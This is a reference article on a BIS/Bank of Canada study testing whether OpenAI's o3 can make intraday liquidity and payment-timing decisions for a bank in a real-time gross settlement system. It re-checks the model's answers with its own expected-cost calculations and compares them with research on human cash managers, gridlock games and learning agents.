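# AI agents for cash management in payment systems: the study by Iñaki Aldasoro and Ajit Desai

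## What a bank's cash manager decides and how the study tested an AI on it

Banks settle their large payments to one another through systems that a central bank usually runs. Each bank's cash manager decides how much money to set aside for the day's payments and when to send each one. Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, asked whether a general-purpose AI model could make these decisions, and found that it largely could in simple cases. Given short written scenarios, OpenAI's model o3 recommended much the same precautions that they expect of a prudent cash manager, without any training for the job. They conclude that banks could automate routine parts of the work, provided a person still approves or overrides what the AI proposes.

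Iñaki Aldasoro is an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which serves the world's central banks, and Ajit Desai is a researcher at the Bank of Canada. Both employers published the study on 26 November 2025, the BIS as Working Paper 1310 and the Bank of Canada, in nearly identical text, as Staff Working Paper 2025-35. Aldasoro and Desai also condensed it into a policy brief for SUERF, a European network for research on money and finance. A revised version appeared in the summer of 2026 in the *Journal of Financial Market Infrastructures*, whose *Editor's Letter* (2026) introduced it as one of three papers in the issue dated June. The study presents the views of Aldasoro and Desai, not those of the BIS or the Bank of Canada.

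### Why settling in full takes so much money

A real-time gross settlement (RTGS) system settles large payments between banks one by one, immediately and in full. Each bank in the system has an account at the central bank. When a customer of Bank A pays $10 million to a customer of Bank B, the system moves $10 million from A's account to B's, and nobody can reverse the transfer.

The sums are very large. Fedwire, the American system, settles more than $4.7 trillion on an average day, according to a Federal Reserve announcement carried by Business Wire in July 2025. CHAPS, the British system, settled about £412 billion a day in the second quarter of 2026, across some 215,000 payments, according to the Bank of England's *Average daily RTGS settlement volumes*. Payments Canada, which operates Canada's Lynx system, reports in its *Lynx Disclosure* (2025) that Lynx averaged C$386 billion a day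 in 2024. The euro area's system is T2, which replaced TARGET2 in March 2023, though Aldasoro and Desai still use the old name. According to the Bundesbank's *What is T2?*, it handles a total close to the euro area's gross domestic product every five days.

Many countries used to settle payments differently. Banks exchanged payment instructions all day, and the system settled only the net differences at the end. This took little money because most of what a bank owed cancelled against what others owed it. But until settlement, the banks were in effect lending to one another, and if one failed in the afternoon, the others could lose money. The Bank of Canada's *An Overview of Lynx, Canada's High-Value Payment System* (2022) gives this build-up of risk as the reason central banks preferred gross settlement. RTGS removes the credit risk between participants but requires more liquidity, meaning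 money that a bank can use at a given moment to make payments. A bank that wants to send $10 million at 9 a.m. needs the whole $10 million then, even if it will receive $9.9 million an hour later.

In Lynx this money comes from three sources: a loan from the central bank for the day, a deposit the bank left there overnight, and payments from other banks. To get the loan, a bank must allocate collateral, typically securities, by 11:45 p.m., before the next payment day opens at 12:30 a.m. It can borrow up to the value of that collateral, minus a deduction for possible price falls. It can add more collateral during the day if it has any unallocated.

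The loan bears no interest, since the bank repays it by the end of the same cycle. The cost comes from the collateral, because a bond pledged for an intraday loan cannot also back something more profitable. Regulation can raise this cost. Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, British banks used the same stock of liquid assets as a reserve against a crisis and as funding for ordinary payments. Later rules required two separate pools, according to the Bank of England's *Liquidity Saving Mechanism User Guide* (2021).

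Incoming payments are the cheap source of liquidity. Using them to fund outgoing payments is called recycling, and it lets the same money settle many payments in one day. A bank that could count on perfect recycling would need very little initial liquidity, the amount it sets aside before the day starts. No bank can count on it, because other banks decide when to pay.

### The two decisions

Aldasoro and Desai reduce the cash manager's job to choosing how much initial liquidity to take and how fast to release payments during the day. An invented example shows how these choices interact. A bank has to pay $40 million at 9 a.m., $30 million at 11 a.m. and $30 million at 2 p.m. It expects $60 million from another bank at noon. Each $1 million of initial liquidity costs it $100 for the day.

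| Initial liquidity | Cost | If the $60 million arrives at noon | If it arrives at 4 p.m. |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | $10,000 | No payment waits | No payment waits |
| $70 million | $7,000 | No payment waits | The 2 p.m. payment waits two hours |
| $40 million | $4,000 | The 11 a.m. payment waits one hour | The 11 a.m. payment waits five hours, the 2 p.m. payment two |

This is the liquidity–delay trade-off. With $40 million, the bank has nothing left after its first payment, so it faces a $30 million shortfall at 11 a.m. If the incoming money arrives on time, the bank saves $3,000 compared with the middle row and keeps one payee waiting for an hour. That is probably worthwhile for a supplier's invoice, but it may not be for a payment with a strict settlement deadline. The bank has to choose how much money to start with before it knows whether the incoming money will be on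 time.

The second choice comes up even when the first has gone well. Suppose the bank took $70 million and paid out the first $40 million, leaving $30 million. At 10:45, it hears that a client may need to send an urgent $30 million at 11:30. If the bank releases the ordinary 11 a.m. payment on time, any urgent payment will have to wait for the noon receipt. It can hold the ordinary payment back to keep the money free, but the urgent one may never come. The first scenario in the study has this structure.

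The problem is harder than a budgeting exercise because the $60 million also depends on the other bank's cash manager, who may be holding it back until this bank pays. The Bank of England says in its CHAPS guide that waiting for other people's money is cheaper than using one's own, and that whichever bank pays first is at a disadvantage. If every bank waits, the result is gridlock, with payments stuck even though the banks together may have enough money to settle them. Morten Bech and Rodney Garratt modelled this in 2003 as a game between two banks. In Aldasoro and Desai's summary, the game can have more than one equilibrium, depending on how the cost of liquidity compares with the cost of delay.

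### What fixed rules already do

Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge in a footnote that predefined rules already execute simple decisions, particularly for small, non-urgent payments and everyday liquidity management. These rules are now fairly elaborate.

In CHAPS, a bank gives each payment a priority code. Codes 10 to 49 mark a payment as urgent, and it settles immediately if the bank has enough money and has set no limit that blocks it. Codes 50 to 89 send the payment to a queue. Every two minutes, the system pauses urgent settlement for about 20 seconds on average, and an algorithm searches the queues for payments between banks that roughly cancel out and settles them simultaneously.

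The Bank of England's guide gives an example with two banks. Bank A has £400 and owes B £320. Bank B has £200 and owes A £230, which is more than it can cover. If A pays everything while B waits to be paid, A uses £320 of its own money. If A instead sends one £50 payment as urgent and both banks queue the rest, the algorithm sets A's remaining £270 against B's £230, and only £40 more leaves A's account. Bank A then uses £90 in total, without B using any of its own money.

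The Bank of England estimates that this mechanism saved 20 to 30 per cent of intraday liquidity across CHAPS in 2019. Non-urgent payments settle on average only about eight minutes after submission. Lynx has a similar arrangement. Its queue does not settle payments strictly in order of arrival, and an offsetting algorithm called Gridlock Buster runs periodically. Lynx also has targets for how much each bank should send over the day, so that banks do not all delay their payments.

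CHAPS has a setting for the kind of caution that the study tests for. A bank can reserve part of its balance, called "headroom", for urgent payments only, and queued payments cannot use it. Once the headroom is set, the bank doesn't need a language model to hold money back. But someone still has to decide how large the headroom should be each morning, which payments to code as urgent, and how much collateral to commit overnight, and a language model might help with those decisions.

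A language model is attractive because it can take a description of the situation in ordinary words and return advice, even if nobody has written a rule for that situation. In an earlier study, Desai, Pablo Castro and others had software agents learn liquidity policies by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error in a simulated payment system. That approach needs every cost as a number in advance, and a great deal of training. Aldasoro and Desai compare it to teaching a child about payments from scratch, whereas a language model can start from a paragraph of text. The fixed rules have a clear advantage over both approaches, because a bank can read them and know beforehand what they will do.

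### How the authors put the question to the model

Aldasoro and Desai ran the main experiments with o3, a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. They used it through the ordinary ChatGPT website with default settings. They did not train it further on payments, and their prompts contain no worked examples of good cash management.

That is what they mean by the absence of domain-specific training. But a large body of public training text very likely includes descriptions of RTGS systems and standard advice about keeping a buffer. The experiments therefore test whether o3 can apply general knowledge to a described case, but they cannot show whether it worked out the principle of caution for itself.

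Each of the three main prompts tells the model to pretend to be a cash manager at a bank. The first gives it $10 of liquidity, two $1 payments in the queue and the possibility of an urgent $10 payment in the next period, and asks what it would do now. This prompt mentions no costs, so the model has to infer that delaying the urgent payment would be worse than delaying the small ones. The second prompt adds a probable incoming payment and gives probabilities. In the third, the model has to choose the initial liquidity for three periods, given percentage costs for liquidity and delay. All three prompts ask for a brief answer.

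Aldasoro and Desai left out the features of any particular payment system because they wanted to test basic decisions, and because Fedwire, Lynx and the others differ in architecture, liquidity arrangements and rules. This keeps the prompts short, but it also means the model had no priority codes, offsetting algorithm or sending targets, all of which a cash manager in London or Toronto has.

Because a language model can give different answers to the same question, Aldasoro and Desai ran each main prompt ten times, each time in a new session so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They then changed the probabilities in all three prompts, and in the first they also changed the payment sizes and the word "urgent".

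By the time the paper came out, OpenAI no longer listed o3 on the ChatGPT website, though programmers could still use it. Aldasoro and Desai tried key scenarios on the newer GPT-5 and report in a footnote that the results were consistent, but give no figures. In a separate exercise, they used ChatGPT's agent mode under GPT-5 to fill in an online form of multiple-choice questions about cash management. This is closer to the usual meaning of "AI agent", a system that plans and carries out steps towards a goal, than the three main experiments, in which the AI only gave advice.

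Aldasoro and Desai write that they "simulate" payment scenarios, by which they mean that they described the scenarios to o3 in a few sentences written by hand. They did not use a payment simulator, which is software that runs thousands of transactions through a model of the system. They also did not use data from a real payment system or ask human cash managers the same questions. They describe a future assistant that would draw on live payment queues, past payment patterns and collateral records, but o3 had only the written sentences. Each run of the main experiments ended with the model's answer. No money moved afterwards, and the scenario did not continue to a next period in which the urgent payment might or might not arrive.

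## Three written scenarios: what the model answered and whether the sums support it

In each of the three scenarios, o3 gave the same answer in at least eight of ten runs. Only the prompt about how much money to set aside for the day contains nearly enough figures to work out the cheapest answer, and the arithmetic supports o3's answer to it. It does not support o3's choice between two payments to send, a choice that Aldasoro and Desai call "not fully optimal". They did not calculate expected costs for any scenario, so the cost figures, break-even points and shortfall risks below are this reference's own unless attributed to the paper or to o3.

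### An urgent payment that may never come

The bank has $10 available and two $1 payments in its queue, and an urgent $10 payment may arise in the next period. After about five seconds of reasoning, o3 recommended delaying both small payments to keep the whole $10 for the urgent one. It did so in all ten runs.

Aldasoro and Desai then specified a probability for the urgent payment and lowered it step by step. The last column of the table shows how costly delaying that payment would have to be for o3's answer to be worthwhile.

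| Chance of the urgent payment | Runs in which o3 held both payments back | Break-even cost of delaying the urgent payment, per dollar, as a multiple of the cost for the small ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10 of 10 | 0.6 |
| 20% | 10 of 10 | 1.2 |
| 10% | 10 of 10 | 2.2 |
| 5% | 10 of 10 | 4.2 |
| 1% | 10 of 10 | 20 |
| 0.5% | 10 of 10 | 40 |
| 0.25% | 9 of 10 | 80 |
| 0.1% | 7 of 10 | 200 |

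The multiples come from comparing the delays under two choices. If the bank holds back the small payments, $2 waits for one period, and for a second if the urgent payment arises and uses up the money. If the bank sends the small payments, it has $8 left, so if the urgent $10 payment arises, it has to wait for a period because it cannot be split. The two choices cost the same when 2(1 + *p*) = 10*pk*, where *p* is the chance of the urgent payment and *k* is the multiple.

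The prompt gives no costs, so nobody can prove any of these answers right or wrong. Even a multiple of 200 is not absurd for a payment with a strict settlement deadline. But in their third scenario, Aldasoro and Desai set the cost of delay at 1.5 per cent for an urgent payment and 1 per cent for an ordinary one, a multiple of only 1.5. At that multiple, holding back is worthwhile only if the urgent payment is more than about 15 per cent likely. In six of the eight rows, the bank would have done better to send the small payments. The case for waiting would be weaker still if the bank could borrow the missing $2 during the day, as Lynx allows a bank with spare collateral to do.

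In their policy brief *From prompts to payments*, Aldasoro and Desai present the fact that the answer held steady "down to very low odds" as evidence that the precaution is robust. It could equally mean that the odds had little effect on o3's answer. A cash manager who dreads missing an urgent payment would hold back at both 50 per cent and 0.5 per cent, but so would one who follows a rule of thumb and ignores the odds. The few deviations at 0.25 and 0.1 per cent suggest that the odds had some influence, but only once they were tiny.

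Some evidence suggests that reasoning models can weigh odds when they have all the figures. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared 20 language models' choices between pairs of gambles with those of an imaginary agent who always takes the higher expected payoff. The leading reasoning models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1, came very close to that agent, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. However, the payoffs in those gambles were given in dollars, while o3 had to judge for itself what a delay costs. A more informative test of the first scenario would state both delay costs and check whether the model changes its answer at the right probability.

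The other variations are weaker tests of judgement. Aldasoro and Desai replaced "urgent" with "important", "priority", "time-sensitive" and "high-delay cost", and o3 held the payments back in all 40 runs. It also held them back in 30 runs with the amounts in thousands, millions and billions of dollars. Since the payments and the liquidity grew together, the decision was the same at every scale and the answer should have been too.

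### Sending $1 and keeping $2 back

The second scenario adds a possible incoming payment. The bank again has $10, but its queue now holds one payment of $1 and another of $2. The bank has a 90 per cent chance of receiving $2 from another bank in the first period and a 50 per cent chance of having to make an urgent $10 payment in the second. In nine of ten runs, o3 recommended sending the $1 and holding the $2. In the other run, it recommended holding both.

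| Sent in the first period | Left waiting | Chance of a shortfall on the urgent payment | Size of the shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $3 | None | None |
| $1 | $2 | 5% | $1 |
| $2 | $1 | 5% | $2 |
| Both | Nothing | 50% | $1, or $3 if the incoming $2 fails to arrive |

Sending $1 leaves the bank with $9, or $11 if the incoming payment arrives. Sending $2 leaves it with $8 or $10. Either way, the bank comes up short only if the incoming payment doesn't arrive and the urgent one arises. The chance of that is 10 per cent of 50 per cent, or 5 per cent.

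If any shortfall delays the whole urgent payment, it costs the same whatever its size. Sending $2 is then better than sending $1, because the risk is the same and less money sits in the queue. If the bank can instead borrow what is missing, the cost grows in proportion to the shortfall. The expected cost of sending $1 is then exactly halfway between the expected costs of sending nothing and sending $2, so sending $1 can at best tie for the lowest cost.

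This result assumes that delaying $2 costs twice as much as delaying $1. If every late payment costs the same whatever its size, sending the $1 can be the best choice, because it clears one payment while risking the smaller shortfall. It can also be best if the cost of a shortfall rises faster than its size. The prompt doesn't rule out either case, but o3's explanation used neither.

Aldasoro and Desai object to the answer on similar grounds, because it neither preserves all the liquidity nor takes the full risk of sending the $2 payment. They point out that, with the likely inflow, the bank could have settled the $2 payment and still covered the urgent one. In their discussion they also praise the choice of the $1 payment as dynamic prioritisation that takes account of opportunity cost, but the arithmetic supports their objection better.

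o3 explained that it would hold the $2 payment "until I see if the extra $2 arrives". Waiting for information is a good idea here, but it does not justify sending the $1. A bank that can wait within the period should send nothing at first. It can release the $2 payment if the $2 arrives and otherwise keep holding it, so it has $10 for the urgent payment either way. By sending the $1 straight away, o3 accepted the 5 per cent risk before learning whether the $2 would arrive. Even if the money came in, the bank could not safely send the $2 payment, because its balance would fall from $11 to $9.

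The answer is also hard to reconcile with the one about the two $1 payments. In that scenario, o3 advised against taking a 0.5 per cent chance of a shortfall to send $2 of payments, but here it recommended taking a 5 per cent chance to send $1. If an urgent payment cannot be split, no single cost of delay justifies both recommendations. Holding back at 0.5 per cent makes sense only if delaying an urgent payment costs more than 40 times as much per dollar as delaying an ordinary one, while sending the $1 rather than nothing makes sense only if it costs less than twice as much.

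Aldasoro and Desai varied the chance of the incoming $2 between 10 and 95 per cent, and the model's usual answer did not change until that chance exceeded 90 per cent. This is more troubling than the steadiness in the first scenario because, with only a 10 per cent chance of incoming money, sending $1 leaves the bank short 45 per cent of the time. The conservative choice in that case would be to send nothing, although Aldasoro and Desai call the model's answer "conservative".

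They also lowered the chance of the urgent payment. The usual answer stayed the same until the chance fell below 1 per cent, when o3 switched to sending both payments. So it did respond to the odds in this scenario, though the point at which it switched is odd. At 0.5 per cent, sending both carries the same chance of a shortfall that o3 had refused to accept in all ten runs with the two $1 payments, though the payments now total $3 instead of $2.

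### How much money to start with

In the third scenario, the bank chooses its initial liquidity, at a cost of 1.5 per cent of the amount. It then faces three periods:

- In the first, a $5 payment is waiting. Delaying it costs 1 per cent. The bank has a 99 per cent chance of receiving $5 in the same period.
- In the second, an urgent $10 payment arises with a probability of 90 per cent. Delaying it costs 1.5 per cent. The bank again has a 99 per cent chance of receiving $5.
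- In the third, the bank must make any payments still in the queue, and borrow whatever it lacks at a rate above 1.5 per cent.

After 55 seconds, o3 recommended starting with $5. It did so in eight of ten runs and chose a larger amount in the other two.

The prompt does not give the borrowing rate, so the table below assumes 2 per cent. It also assumes that the bank can use incoming money in the period it arrives.

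| Initial liquidity | Cost of the liquidity | Expected cost of delays and borrowing | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $0 | $0 | $0.23 | $0.23 |
| $5 | $0.075 | $0.0045 | $0.08 |
| $10 | $0.15 | Almost nothing | $0.15 |

Five dollars is the best of these amounts. With $5, the bank makes the first payment, receives two payments of $5, and has exactly the $10 it needs for the urgent payment. If one of the incoming payments fails, the bank loses $0.15 by delaying the urgent payment and $0.10 by later borrowing $5. That $0.25 loss is too rare to justify spending another $0.075 a day on liquidity. The assumed borrowing rate hardly matters, since $5 remains cheaper than $10 until the rate reaches roughly 80 per cent.

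The timing of the incoming money matters much more. If the bank could use incoming money only in the following period, it would usually have just $5 when the urgent payment fell due. Starting with $5 would then cost about $0.21 and starting with $10 about $0.15. The prompt's wording about receiving money "in the same period" favours the reading in the table, but it doesn't fix the order of events within a period. The model may have read it differently in the two runs with more liquidity. Aldasoro and Desai do not report the amounts or the reasons in those runs.

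So the recommendation is sound, at least on the natural reading of the prompt, but o3's explanation for it is not. It describes $5 as "just enough to cover the first period's outflow", yet the incoming $5 would cover that payment 99 times out of 100 even if the bank started with nothing. The bank needs the initial $5 because of the urgent payment in the second period, which accounts for nearly all of the $0.23 that starting with nothing would cost.

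The risk figure is wrong as well. ChatGPT's brief summary of the model's reasoning gives the probability of having to borrow, if recycling fails in both periods, as 0.00045, or 0.045 per cent. The chance that the urgent payment arises and both incoming payments fail is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.009 per cent. But the bank is short even if only one of them fails. The chance of the urgent payment arising and at least one incoming payment failing is 0.9 × (1 − 0.99²), or about 1.8 per cent, roughly 40 times the figure in the summary.

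The number may be an amount of money that o3 treated as a probability. Multiplying 0.009 per cent by $5 gives $0.00045, the average amount the bank would borrow if it had started with $10. This is a guess, and the mistake could have occurred when the system summarised the reasoning. Aldasoro and Desai reproduce the figure without comment and take the reasoning as a sign that the model can evaluate the trade-offs.

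Correcting the figure does not change the recommendation, but it would matter to a person who had to approve the recommendation. If every day looked like this one, a risk of 1.8 per cent would mean a late urgent payment about once every 56 working days, and a risk of 0.045 per cent would mean one about every nine years. A manager might want to discuss the first risk but accept the second without discussion.

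Aldasoro and Desai report that o3 set aside less when incoming money became more likely, and more when the urgent payment became more likely. Both changes are in the right direction. With everything else as in the prompt, the cheapest amount to set aside drops from $10 to $5 once the first incoming payment is more than about 67 per cent likely. It rises from nothing to $5 once the urgent payment is more than about 30 per cent likely, and stays at $5 even if that payment is certain. Aldasoro and Desai don't give the amounts o3 chose, so a reader can't tell whether it changed its recommendation near these points.

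### What ten runs can show

In the three scenarios, the model gave its usual answer in ten, nine and eight out of ten runs, and Aldasoro and Desai conclude that consistency drops slightly as complexity increases. They may be right, but only three of the thirty answers deviated, and a model that gave its usual answer 90 per cent of the time in every scenario could easily produce the same counts. Even the ten identical answers don't prove that the model is consistent, because a model that deviated in a quarter of its runs would still produce them about once in 18 sets of ten runs.

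The evidence is stronger for the scenario with the two $1 payments. o3 gave the same answer in all 140 runs, which included changes to the wording and amounts and every probability tested, down to 0.5 per cent. For the other two scenarios, Aldasoro and Desai describe the effect of changing the probabilities in a few sentences, without tables or numbers of runs. One of those descriptions mentions "two $1 payments" in the scenario that has a $1 and a $2 payment, so it is unclear what o3 recommended in the runs where its answer differed.

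Ge and colleagues also used ten runs per condition, and found that raising the number to 50 changed little. But they had many conditions to compare and could check each choice against an expected payoff. Getting the same answer repeatedly doesn't by itself show that the answer is good. For example, o3 recommended sending only the $1 in nine of ten runs.

Repeated runs are still necessary with newer models. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 through two sets of tasks, five times per task. Even the latest models were only modestly consistent in whether they succeeded on the same task each time. The tasks involved web browsing, files and customer service, and had many steps that could go wrong, so the results do not carry over directly to a one-paragraph question about payments. As tasks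 grew harder, some models became less consistent and others more consistent. Rephrasing whole instructions also affected some models much more than others, though Aldasoro and Desai changed only a single word.

In the revised version for the *Journal of Financial Market Infrastructures*, Aldasoro and Desai state their main finding more cautiously. They wrote in the working paper's abstract that the AI agent "closely" replicates prudential practices, but in the journal abstract they call its recommendations "broadly consistent" with them. Both o3 and GPT-5, the model they used for a brief check, date from 2025. No one appears to have published a rerun of the three scenarios on a 2026 model, although the working paper contains the full prompts, each only a paragraph long.

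## How far the results can be compared with human cash managers and real payment systems

Aldasoro and Desai write in the working paper's abstract that the agent "closely replicates key prudential cash-management practices". They base this on a comparison of o3's answers with a description of cash managers from earlier research, including Desai's own. In that description, cash managers conserve liquidity for urgent payments and use past experience to judge how much incoming money they can recycle. o3's answers fit the description, but so would almost any cautious answer, because it doesn't specify how much to conserve or at what odds.

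No human cash managers answered the same questions, so nobody knows whether they would also hold back two $1 payments when the chance of an urgent payment is only 0.5 per cent. Banks' payment records would have offered another comparison. Desai, Lu and colleagues (2023) used such data in *From LVTS to Lynx* to measure how Canadian banks' behaviour changed when Lynx replaced LVTS, the country's previous large-value payment system.

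### What banks do with their money

Banks fund most of their payments with money they receive from each other. In *Intraday liquidity around the world*, Alexandrova Kabadjova, Badev and colleagues (2023) examined payment data from nine systems, some of it going back to 2003. On average, the liquidity that banks drew from their own reserves or borrowed from the central bank equalled 15 per cent of the value of their payments. This share varied widely between countries. Each unit of liquidity supported about 13 units of payments in Britain but only 2.5 in Denmark.

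In the third scenario, o3's bank starts with $5 and may have to make $15 of payments, which is three times its starting cash by this reference's calculation. That ratio is closer to Denmark's than to Britain's, but it reveals little about o3's judgement, because a bank with two payments to make has far fewer chances to reuse incoming money than one with thousands.

Banks also routinely wait for incoming money before paying, as o3 did when it held a $2 payment until it knew whether another $2 would arrive. Afonso, Duffie and colleagues found in *How abundant are reserves?* that banks' outgoing payments remain highly sensitive to incoming ones even when the banks hold large reserves.

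The Canadian evidence fits the idea of a cautious buffer less well. Garratt, Lu and Tian (2023), in *How Banks Create Gridlock to Save Liquidity*, followed the banks through the first weeks of Lynx, which opened on 30 August 2021. The Bank of Canada's bond purchases had left the banks with so much money that most payments settled at once, leaving few for the offsetting algorithm. Lynx queued a payment only if the sender was short of money in the stream used for that payment. To make their payments queue, most of the banks began on 16 September to move money into a second stream that hardly anyone used for payments.

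Balances in the main stream fell by 76 per cent. Queued payments rose from C$23.7 billion to C$53.6 billion a day, and the average dollar settled about 20 minutes later, but each dollar of liquidity used supported about 15 per cent more payments. Garratt and colleagues discussed their findings with cash managers at the major banks, who largely confirmed them.

These cash managers deliberately ran short because they could still get at the money. One bank, for example, moved funds back at about 4 p.m. and 5 p.m. to clear its queue. The banks also behaved so differently that an AI agent that closely copied one would be a poor copy of another. Some cut their balances by about 95 per cent, while four, three of which already had very low balances, made no cut.

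o3's concern for large urgent payments does have support in the data. Rivadeneyra and Zhang (2022), in *Payment Coordination and Liquidity Efficiency in the New Canadian Wholesale Payments System*, sorted 122 days of Canadian payments by urgency. The more urgent ones, including the Bank of Canada's own, made up less than 2 per cent of payments by number but about 24 per cent by value. Many were payments to other financial systems with fixed deadlines, such as noon or 5 p.m. A cash manager knows that these deadlines are coming, whereas in the first scenario o3 had only "a possibility" to go on.

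Payment records would not be enough to determine whether o3 is too cautious. They show when each payment settled, but they don't record the urgent payments that a cash manager feared but that never came. Researchers would have to ask cash managers how likely an urgent payment must be before they hold money back for it.

Rivadeneyra and Zhang also ran the payments through a simulator of Lynx, with assumptions about how banks would behave. When all the banks sent every payment through the offsetting stream, they needed about C$10 billion of liquidity, and delayed payments waited 19 minutes on average, weighted by value. When the banks chose between the two streams at random, they needed at least about C$25 billion. Banks could not move money between streams in the simulation, which exaggerates the difference. Still, the results suggest that how much liquidity a bank needs depends heavily on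 what the other banks do, and o3's prompts include no other banks that make decisions.

### When waiting suits each bank and costs both

Bech and Garratt (2003), in *The intraday liquidity management game*, studied this dependence with two banks. Each bank starts with no money and has to pay the other $1, either in the morning or in the afternoon. Bech set out the costs in a later article, *Intraday Liquidity Management* (2008). Borrowing $1 from the central bank ties up collateral, which costs *C* for each half of the day. Delaying the payment to the afternoon costs *D*.

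| | B pays in the morning | B pays in the afternoon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pays in the morning | A: *C*; B: *C* | A: 2*C*; B: *D* |
| A pays in the afternoon | A: *D*; B: 2*C* | A: *C* + *D*; B: *C* + *D* |

If A pays early and B waits, A has to borrow for the whole day, while B makes its own payment with A's dollar and borrows nothing. If both wait, both bear the cost of delay and still have to borrow in the afternoon.

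Suppose that *C* is 3 and *D* is 2. If B pays in the morning, A's cost is 3 if it also pays then and 2 if it waits. If B waits, A's cost is 6 if it pays in the morning and 5 if it waits. Waiting is cheaper for A in both cases, and likewise for B. So both wait, which costs each of them 5, although each would have paid only 3 if both had paid in the morning. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which Bech describes as a form of gridlock. It arises whenever collateral costs more than delay. If delay costs more, both banks pay in the morning.

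In Aldasoro and Desai's third prompt, liquidity also costs more than delaying an ordinary payment. A bank in Bech's game would wait with these relative costs, although the two set-ups don't match exactly because Aldasoro and Desai's bank buys its liquidity once for the whole day.

Adding a second bank to the first scenario creates a similar problem. In this report's own version, two banks have $10 each, each owes the other two $1 payments, and each fears it may have to make an urgent $10 payment in the next period. If both send their small payments, each pays out $2, receives $2, and still has $10. If both hold the payments back, as o3 advised, each also has $10, but the payments are delayed. If only one bank sends its payments, it is left with $8. Holding back can therefore make sense for a bank that expects the other to do the same, but it is unnecessary if the other is about to pay. o3's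 advice could not account for this, because the prompt doesn't identify the payees or include what they owe.

Real banks have ways to avoid the dilemma. They deal with one another every day, and Alexandrova Kabadjova and colleagues note that repeated play can produce cooperation. Sending targets also push banks to pay early. In Lynx, the targets are 25 per cent of the day's value by 10 a.m., 60 per cent by 1 p.m. and 80 per cent by 4:30 p.m.

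An offsetting algorithm changes the incentives again. Garratt and colleagues model a bank that can either fund its payments at a cost of *f* per dollar or leave its account empty and let the algorithm net them. In the two-bank case, leaving the account empty has two costs, a small delay, *δ*, and the effort of moving the money out, *c*. If *δ* + *c* is less than *f*, both banks leave their accounts empty and are better off than if they had funded their payments. The Canadian banks' behaviour after 16 September fits this prediction.

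But the algorithm can only match payments that banks have submitted, not those they hold in their own internal queues. o3's advice to "delay" two $1 payments could mean holding them internally or submitting them to wait in the system's queue. In CHAPS, the bank could submit them as non-urgent. In Lynx, as Garratt and colleagues describe it, a bank with $10 in the main stream could not queue them there, because they would settle immediately. It would have to hold them internally or move its money out of the stream first.

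### The 99 per cent in the third scenario

o3 treated the 99 per cent chance of each incoming $5 as a fact about the world, as the prompt invited it to. In a payment system it would be a forecast of what other cash managers will do, and they might change their minds.

The table, calculated for this reference, shows what happens if both probabilities fall together. The calculation keeps the earlier assumptions, including a borrowing rate of 2 per cent, and treats the two receipts as independent.

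| Chance of each incoming $5 | Expected total cost of starting with $5 | Expected total cost of starting with $10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | $0.08 | $0.15 |
| 90% | $0.12 | $0.15 |
| 80% | $0.16 | $0.16 |
| 70% | $0.20 | $0.17 |

Below about 80 per cent, $10 becomes the cheaper choice. That threshold is a few percentage points lower if the bank may hold back its first payment when the first receipt doesn't arrive. o3's choice of $5 therefore leaves a fair margin for error in the forecast.

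However, receipts may not fail independently. After Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, banks in the British system delayed payments, apparently targeting banks they considered riskier, according to research reviewed by Alexandrova Kabadjova and colleagues. A bank that others consider risky could therefore lose several receipts at once. If the two incoming $5 payments either both arrive or both fail, starting with $10 no longer helps much, because if they fail, the bank would have only $5 towards the urgent $10 after making its first payment. Starting with $5 then remains the cheapest choice until the probability of the receipts arriving falls to a little over 50 per cent, when $15 becomes the cheapest. But a bank that starts with $5 is short of the whole $10 whenever the receipts fail.

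The forecast would also be less reliable if the other banks were as cautious as o3 was in the first scenario. If the incoming $5 payments were ordinary ones for the banks sending them, those banks might hold them back in case an urgent payment came up.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

Desai's earlier reinforcement-learning study does include an opponent. In *Estimating policy functions in payment systems using reinforcement learning* (2025), Castro, Desai and colleagues trained two software agents to choose how much liquidity to provide at the start of the day. The agents started with no information about the payments, the rules of the game or each other's strategies.

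In a simplified setting, both of Castro and colleagues' agents learned the policy that minimised the cost of processing their own payments. In more complex settings, they learned to reduce their liquidity costs, according to the summary on the trade site Finadium. Castro and colleagues could check the simple case against a known optimum, but the answers to Aldasoro and Desai's first two prompts can't be checked this way because the prompts give no costs.

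The two studies leave out different parts of the problem. Castro and colleagues had not yet included urgent payments, payments that a bank cannot split, or more than two banks. They also had not yet trained agents to choose the initial liquidity and the timing of payments together. Aldasoro and Desai's first scenario for o3 consists almost entirely of payments that are urgent or cannot be split, but their study has no opponent and no consequences from which the model could learn.

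Galbiati and Soramäki (2007), in *A competitive multi-agent model of interbank payment systems*, simulated a group of more than two learning banks over many days. Each bank adjusted its liquidity based on its own past choices and results and the average choice of the others. The banks committed more liquidity as delay became more expensive relative to liquidity. When there were fewer banks, they used less liquidity for a given level of payments. All payments were the same size, and none was urgent.

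Aldasoro and Desai suggest that language models may be a "more efficient and flexible alternative" to reinforcement learning. They are right that language models are easier to set up. Adding an urgent payment to a prompt takes one sentence, while Castro and colleagues expect that urgent payments might require new algorithms and neural networks. But this is partly because o3 had a simpler task. It answered once, and no other bank responded to its choice, whereas the trained agents each faced an opponent that was also learning. Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that the earlier set-up was more complex and that their own agent considers "solely its own private costs and risks".

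Aldasoro and Desai also count interpretability as an advantage of prompting, since the model explains its choice in words. The explanation is useful only if it is correct, and in the third scenario o3 gave the wrong reason for starting with $5. A fair comparison of the two methods would put a language model in the same two-bank game as the trained agents, with the same costs, for many simulated days.

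### Several language models in one system

Desai has since worked on this question with Furkan Danisman, Francisco Rivadeneyra and two others. Danisman's website lists their paper, *Strategic Interactions of AI Agents in Payment Systems* (2026), as published in the International Conference on Payments and Securities Settlement, but gives no results.

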